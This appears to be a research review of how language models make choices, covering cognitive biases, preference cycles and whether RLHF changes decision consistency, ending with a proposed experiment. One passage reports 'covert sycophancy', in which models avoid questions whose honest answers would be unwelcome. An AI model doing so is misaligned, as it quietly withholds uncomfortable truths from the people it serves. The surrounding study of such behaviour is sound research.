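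Some of the tests told the model what goal to pursue. With a clear goal and known probabilities, a model can calculate the expected value of each option and pick the highest, so the score partly measures arithmetic. Tak and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in more detail. With thinking on, it took a gamble almost exactly when its expected value was higher than the certain payment. The model showed little sign of weighting losses more heavily than gains, as people do.

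Qwen3-4B still had other faults. It named lower selling prices than buying prices for the same objects, the reverse of the usual human pattern. If it traded at such prices, someone could buy a mug from it for $4, sell it back for $5 and repeat the trade. It also asked for less compensation for a longer wait than for a shorter one, although a larger Qwen3 model did not. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to feel mildly afraid, it stopped gambling, however good the odds. In its thinking, it treated the fear as a reason not to gamble, which made its choices easier to manipulate.

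Longer thinking may do little for decisions that don't reduce to a calculation. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on 30 short management scenarios. Each scenario had two versions with the same relevant facts, and one version added something that biases people, such as an arbitrary number before an estimate. The models answered on a scale with n options. The bias score was

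$$s=k\,\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1}$$

where μ_C is the average answer to the plain version, μ_T is the average answer to the altered one, and k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. On an 11-point scale, a shift from 5 to 7 in that direction scores 0.2. Any score other than 0 means that an irrelevant detail changed the answer.

Kraishan requested thinking budgets of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and found no model whose bias reliably shrank with more thinking. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the average size of the bias was 0.243 without thinking and 0.299 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens of thinking at every budget above zero, so the experiment can't show how several thousand tokens would have affected its bias.

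An arbitrary number pulled every model's estimates towards it, as it does with people. Describing the same choice as a gain or a loss also changed the answers, but unexpectedly in the opposite direction to the human effect. A check that looked only for the human pattern would have missed this reversal. Kraishan suggests that training models to sound rational may have overcorrected them, though the experiment did not test this. The experiment used only five scenarios for each kind of bias, so the results for the other four kinds are less certain.

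Asking the models to repeat the numbers in the prompt before answering slightly reduced the arbitrary number's influence on their answers in all five scenarios where this was tried. The reduction narrowly missed statistical significance, but the request is an easy precaution.

The two studies are compatible if thinking helps mainly when it turns a choice into a calculation. A model can compare a certain payment with a gamble by following a step-by-step method. There is no such method for judging whether to keep funding a troubled project, and more thinking may only produce a longer justification for the first answer.

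### Choices that a model must act on

All of these experiments test what a model would choose, and most of the choices have no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models, including OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, to start on the tasks they chose. For example, a model might choose between two questions from the website Quora and then have to answer the one it chose.

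More capable models had fewer preference cycles. On the Quora questions, the correlation between a general capability score and the rate of cycles was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Position bias explained part of this correlation, because a model that often picks the first option regardless of content will produce cycles. Without the six models that had the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, removing such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

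Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, since a choice that depends on position is inconsistent whatever its cause. This fairly describes how the models behave, but the corrected figures are more useful for judging whether more capable models have more stable values, and they provide modest evidence for that. More capable models also tend to be newer and to have had different post-training, so the correlation can't show that capability itself reduces cycles.

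The preferences themselves were sometimes unhelpful. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The average effect was equivalent to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the uncomfortable truth without having to flatter anyone.

Consistent choices need not carry over into other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, from their choices between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, both for GPT-5.4 mini and on average across the seven models.

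Zhou and Ackerman then had each model write essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund one of those outcomes if the model's work won. For each task, the model wrote one version for an outcome it had ranked highly and one for an outcome it had ranked low. Three language models judged the two versions without knowing which outcome each was written for.

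If better work makes a preferred outcome more likely, a model that maximises expected utility should work harder for it. None of the seven models did so reliably. The work for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The result did not change when the gap in fitted utility was larger or when the models could reason before writing essays.

The models could have done better with the ordinary prompt, because when the prompt simply urged them to try hard, their work won 76.8% of comparisons with work from the ordinary one. They also responded to some outcomes. Work that would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the prompt named no prize.

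Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices don't reveal desires that motivate a model. Another possibility is that post-training teaches a model to put the same effort into a legitimate task regardless of who benefits, which most users would want. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it didn't include the largest models. In either case, the utilities that predicted GPT-5.4 mini's forced choices didn't predict how well it wrote.

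## Does RLHF make those choices more or less consistent?

Post-training has made language models less consistent on some tests and more consistent on others, and the available comparisons can't show how much of either change is due to RLHF. The most worrying result is that later models in the GPT-3 family switched between gambles in a way that violates the independence axiom. But flaws in the comparison with the base model make the base model look more consistent than it probably was.

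### The certainty effect in the GPT-3 family

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested three versions of GPT-3 on two choices. The first was between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and the second was between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. People often choose the $3,000 only when it is certain, which psychologists call the certainty effect and which breaks the independence axiom.

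The researchers varied the amounts and the wording and used every order of the options. They then calculated a bias score:

$$B=\text{share choosing the target when the bias is present}-\text{share choosing it otherwise}$$

The target here is the smaller prize. If a model chose it 80% of the time when that prize was certain and 13% of the time when both options were risky, the score would be 0.67.

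A second test measured the decoy effect. Suppose one phone costs $200 and has a quality rating of 60, and another costs $400 and has a rating of 80. A shop then adds a third phone at $450 with a rating of 75. It is worse than the $400 phone on both counts, so nobody should buy it, but it can make the $400 phone look like a better deal. A buyer who switches from the $200 phone to the $400 phone because of the third phone violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The researchers scored decoys that favoured the cheaper product separately from those that favoured the more expensive one.

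The third test measures belief bias, which concerns logic rather than preferences. The argument "all diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but people tend to accept it because the conclusion is true. The researchers compared such arguments with ones of the same logical form about invented objects.

| Test | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
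|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Decoy favouring the expensive option | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper option | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Davinci is the original GPT-3 base model. According to OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-002 was made by supervised fine-tuning on examples that labellers wrote and on model answers that they gave the top rating. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 descend from a later base model that was also trained on code, not directly from davinci.

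Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 therefore comes closest to a test of RLHF, and the certainty effect was nearly three times as large in text-davinci-003. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, however, because labellers' ratings had already helped to select the training examples for text-davinci-002. Itzhak and colleagues add that OpenAI has not published enough about the training to rule out other differences between the two models.

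They had no access to GPT-4's base model, so they compared the finished GPT-4 with text-davinci-003. They first gave each model one unrelated question and answer to show the format. The certainty effect was smaller in GPT-4 (0.20) than in text-davinci-003 (0.43). But a decoy that favoured the expensive option shifted GPT-4's choices by 0.38 and had no effect on text-davinci-003's.

### What the bias scores can hide

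In the decoy test, davinci almost always chose the last option. A model that always does this picks the target half the time when there are two options in random order, and a third of the time when there are three. Its score would be 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17, which is almost exactly what davinci got. The same model would score 0 on the certainty test, as would tossing a coin, so a score of 0.00 is no evidence that davinci had a utility function.

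A positive score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's preferences violate the independence axiom either. Suppose a model slightly prefers the $3,000 but chooses with some random error, following the Bradley-Terry formula. In the riskier condition, every chance of winning is a quarter as large, so the gap in expected utility is also a quarter as large, and the model's choices are closer to an even split. If it chooses the $3,000 60% of the time there, the odds of that choice are 1.5 to 1. When the $3,000 is certain, the odds rise to 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and the model chooses it 84% of the time. That gives a score of 0.24, the same as text-davinci-002's, without any conflict in the model's preferences.

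Random error of this kind can produce a score of at most about 0.28, so it can't explain text-davinci-003's 0.67.

The researchers also elicited choices from base and post-trained models in different ways. They let the post-trained models write an answer, but for the base models they compared the probabilities of a fixed list of answers, because those models often replied with more questions. A small check suggested that this difference mattered little. The format of the prompt had a larger effect. Adding one unrelated example to the prompt lowered text-davinci-003's certainty score from 0.67 to 0.43, a change as large as the gap between davinci and text-davinci-002.

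Examples had the opposite effect on the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model, raising its certainty score from 0.03 to 0.31. The instruction-tuned version had a similar score, 0.29, without examples. The base model may have had the bias all along but shown it only when examples made the task clear. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-3, because Davinci's scores stayed low with examples.

The belief-bias scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that called every argument valid would treat real and invented objects alike and so score 0. The GPT-3 models' bias scores rose as the models became more accurate at logic, which is expected if davinci was too poor at the task to be misled by beliefs.

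The closer a score is to zero, the more consistent the model's choices are. A negative score means only that the model shifts in the opposite direction to people. By this measure, text-davinci-003 was more consistent than davinci in both decoy tests but much less consistent in the certainty test.

### Pre-training or the fine-tuning data?

If fine-tuning creates these biases, different base models should develop similar ones when fine-tuned on the same examples. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning two open base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, each on its own set of example answers and, separately, on the other's. The study ran each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 biases in the 12 resulting models.

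Each model's 32 scores formed a list, and the researchers calculated the distances between lists. They grouped the models first by base model and then by fine-tuning data, and checked which grouping fitted better. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to those in the other group:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

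The average is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap. It was 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by base model and 0.028 when they grouped them by fine-tuning data. On average, models with different base models were 12% further apart than models with the same one, compared with a 4% difference for fine-tuning data.

The researchers conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pre-training. Their data support the comparison, but 0.104 is a low score, so a model's base explains only a modest part of its pattern of biases. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of pre-training text. To save computing power, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, which might have preserved more of the original pattern. However,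 they found the same grouping in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

The experiment also shows that fine-tuning does not always push a model towards human biases. In the original versions of the two models, fine-tuning raised T5's certainty score from 0.09 to 0.17 but lowered OLMo's from 0.00 to −0.13. OLMo had become less likely to choose the smaller prize when that prize was certain. This is the reverse of the human bias, but a negative score indicates no more consistency than a positive score of the same size.

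The 2023 and 2025 findings can both be right, because fine-tuning may increase the size of a bias while pre-training influences which biases a model develops. Neither set of open models went through reinforcement learning, so the 2025 experiment can't explain the jump between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

### Intuitive errors in GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The same two models barely differed on another kind of test. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. The cooker costs $80, but text-davinci-003 answered $160. Other questions contained a false assumption, such as that whales have gills.

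| Model | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 7% | 82.5% | 10.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | 6.5% | 88% | 5.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 10.5% | 83% | 6.5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 79.5% | 8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

The model text-davinci-003 had already gone through RLHF and still gave the tempting answer 83% of the time, so RLHF was not enough to remove these errors. The large improvement came with ChatGPT, which also went through RLHF but differed from text-davinci-003 in ways that OpenAI has not fully described.

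One difference was that ChatGPT wrote out its working. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, found written reasoning in 97% of GPT-3.5's answers to the mathematical questions and 85% of GPT-4's. When they told text-davinci-003 to use algebra, the share of tempting answers it gave fell from 80% to 29%, but only 28% of its answers were correct, because it often made mistakes in the algebra.

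Written reasoning can't be the whole explanation. When Hagendorff and colleagues demanded the shortest possible answer with no working, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%, and GPT-3.5's did not change significantly. They suggest that the ChatGPT models had learned better intuitions from similar tasks. As supporting evidence, text-davinci-003 improved greatly when the prompt included solved examples, and its accuracy on the price questions rose from 0% to 78% after 30 examples.

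These questions have correct answers, so they measure accuracy more directly than consistency. A model could answer all of them correctly and still switch between choosing the $3,000 and $4,000 prizes, because either choice is defensible on its own.

### Biased wording and typos

Opinion surveys allow a more direct test of whether irrelevant changes affect a model's answers. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared base versions of Llama 2 with chat versions that Meta trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They asked each model survey questions in their original form and with changes known to bias people, such as reversing the order of the answers or starting with "Wouldn't you agree that …". They also made changes that don't affect people, such as adding typos or scrambling the letters inside words. Each model answered every version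 50 times.

The chat models generally reacted less than the base models to changes that bias people, especially changes of wording, but they reacted more to typos and scrambled letters. In 29 of the settings, both the base and the chat model changed their answers significantly. The chat model changed more in 23 of these, and its effect was 81% larger on average.

RLHF may thus have made the models more consistent in one respect and less consistent in another. However, some of the changes to the questions could reasonably lead to a different answer. Unlike a typo, removing the middle option from a scale forces a respondent who held the middle view to choose again.

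One mechanism could explain both results. If training makes a model more decisive, a small shift in its leanings changes the probability of an answer more than before near 50%, and less near 0% or 100%. Suppose training raises a model's odds to the fifth power. A typo that moves the base model from 55% to 45% for an answer would then move the chat model from 73% to 27%. But a biased wording that moves the base model from 90% to 80% would leave the chat model above 99%. Tjuatja and colleagues did not test this explanation.

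They also tested two GPT-3.5 models, but without their base versions. More recent work on GPT models also leaves out the base versions. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models, 18 of them GPT models, to vote in an imaginary election. Anyone who votes for A survives, but those who vote for B survive only if enough others do the same. One version of the prompt stressed the danger of choosing B, and the other stressed that everyone would survive if most people chose B. The GPT models chose B 8.9% of the time in the first version and 71.1% in the second.

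That is a very large change for two descriptions of the same rules, and it shows that GPT models are still sensitive to framing after post-training. The change isn't necessarily inconsistent, though, because a voter who wants to save others should choose B only if enough other people might choose it too, and the wording can reasonably affect what the voter expects of them. A choice that didn't depend on other people's votes would be a better test of consistency.

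### Greater caution is not inconsistency

Fine-tuning can change a model's attitude to risk without making its choices contradict one another. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on about 180 harmless, helpful and honest answers. Before fine-tuning, the model usually described itself as risk-neutral. Afterwards, it called itself risk-averse 98% of the time. It also invested less, and remained cautious even when the prompt told it to seek risk. The fine-tuning did not use reinforcement learning, so the result only suggests what RLHF might do.

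In one of their tests, the model has $10 and can invest any amount, x, in an asset that is equally likely to double in value or become worthless. The model ends up with either 10 + x or 10 − x dollars, so its average outcome is $10 whatever it invests. A model that dislikes risk at all stakes should invest nothing, and one that likes risk should invest everything, so either choice fits a utility function.

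The same is true of the choice between $3,000 and $4,000. A cautious model might have a utility equal to the square root of the money it receives. Its expected utility is then 54.8 for a certain $3,000 and 50.6 for an 80% chance of $4,000. In the riskier pair, the values are 13.7 for the $3,000 and 12.6 for the $4,000. It therefore chooses the $3,000 both times, while a model that maximizes the average amount of money chooses the $4,000 both times. Training that turned the second model into the first would reverse both answers but leave its certainty score at 0.

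A model would be inconsistent if its choices conflicted with each other or with its stated attitude to risk. The researchers found some evidence of consistency in a wider set of 30 chat models. Models that called themselves risk-loving tended to invest more, and a model's rank at small stakes predicted about half of the variation in rank at stakes 10 and 50 times larger.

Consistent caution can make a model worse at its task. The researchers used the Mistral models to predict companies' investment from their earnings calls. Training a model on one quality, such as harmlessness, improved the predictions. The model trained on all three qualities gave almost every company a score near zero, which made its forecasts much less useful.

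### Newcomb's problem

Post-training could also change which decision theory a model's answers follow. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick analysed in 1969. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a player who faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A highly accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both.

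Evidential decision theory treats the player's choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If the predictor is right with probability p, the average winnings are

$$\text{closed box only: }1{,}000{,}000\,p\qquad\text{both boxes: }1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$$

At p = 0.9, these come to $900,000 and $101,000, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box. Under causal decision theory, only what the choice can still affect matters. The money is already in place, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the closed one contains, so causal decision theory recommends taking both.

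In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's own language models on Newcomb's problem, so their results can't show how RLHF affected a GPT model. A change of answer after training would also not by itself be a loss of consistency, because each answer follows from a coherent theory.

A better test would vary the predictor's accuracy. Someone who follows evidential decision theory and cares only about average winnings should take one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%, while someone who follows causal decision theory should never take one box. A model that took one box when the predictor was right 60% of the time and both boxes when it was right 90% of the time would fit neither theory. Researchers could measure how often a base model and its post-trained version show such patterns.

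### A comparison of 120 pairs of models

The broadest recent comparison, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), avoids some of the problems in the GPT-3 study. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart used 120 open base models and a post-trained version of each to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. They read the probabilities of the possible decisions directly from every model instead of letting some models write an answer.

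Base models predicted people's choices better than their post-trained versions did in 213 of 235 comparisons. People in these games often retaliate or respond to how the other player has behaved, and the researchers argue that training on human approval makes models predict more acceptable conduct. Prompt format didn't explain the result, because base models were still the better predictors about five times as often when both versions received plain text and when both received the post-trained model's chat format.

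The pattern reversed when people made a single decision with no history. Post-trained models predicted choices better in 57 of 71 pairs for one-round games and in 62 of 90 pairs for choices between lotteries. In the one-round games, their predictions were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models.

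This suggests that post-training moves models towards textbook answers, but the study measured how well models predict people's choices, not whether the models' own choices are consistent. Accurate prediction can conflict with consistency because many people show the certainty effect. A model that learned to break the independence axiom as they do could predict their lottery choices better. Shapira and colleagues also had no GPT base models to test.

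### An experiment that would isolate RLHF

To find out how RLHF affects consistency, researchers would need to train copies of one base model in different ways and keep everything else the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to study political and religious opinions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three base models with five combinations of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. They controlled what share of the training answers came from each of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans.

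On the questions that the training covered, every combination made the models favour the majority's answers by more than the majority's share of the data. The effect was weaker when GRPO came last than when DPO did. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data could remove a preference left by earlier training, but DPO on the same data left most of it in place. In an experiment on RLHF, every version of the model therefore has to have exactly the same training up to the stage under study.

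The design below adapts this approach to consistency:

| Version | Training after the base model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Base | None | Gives the starting level of consistency |
| 2. SFT | Example answers | Measures the effect of imitation |
| 3. Longer SFT | As version 2, then imitation of the answers that raters preferred | Controls for extra training on the same material |
| 4. RLHF | As version 2, then PPO with a reward model fitted to the raters' comparisons | Measures the effect of RLHF |
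| 5. Random preferences | As version 4, but with the preferred answer in each comparison chosen at random | Controls for the effect of reinforcement learning without human preferences |

If I is a measure of inconsistency, such as the rate of preference cycles, the main result would be the average difference between versions 4 and 3 over S repetitions with different random seeds:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big[I(\text{RLHF}_s)-I(\text{longer SFT}_s)\big]$$

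A positive Δ would mean that RLHF made the model less consistent than training it to imitate the same preferred answers did. If version 5 changed in the same way as version 4, the cause would probably be reinforcement learning in general rather than raters' preferences.

The researchers would have to measure the choices of all five versions in the same way. They could read the probabilities of "A" and "B" from each model, with the options in both orders, and report the effect of order separately. Otherwise, a model like davinci could look consistent by always choosing the last option. Reading exact probabilities from one version and sampling answers from another would repeat the problem in the GLM-4.5 comparison.

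Base models also need a prompt that leads them to answer. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with an unfinished line of structured data, so that a decision was the natural way to complete it. Without that line, the probability that base models assigned to the permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair of models from a test if either assigned those answers less than 80% probability on average, and the same rule would suit this experiment.

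The tests should include choices with more than one defensible answer, such as the $3,000 and $4,000 lotteries, along with decoys, typos, possible preference cycles and sets of related probabilities. Because RLHF tends to make models more decisive, the researchers should repeat the analysis after adjusting each version's temperature so that all are equally decisive on average. Any remaining difference would be better evidence of a change in preferences rather than in decisiveness.

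The experiment would need more than one base model, because OLMo and T5 responded to fine-tuning in opposite directions. Outside researchers could run it on several open models now, but they would need OpenAI's cooperation to run it on GPT-6.
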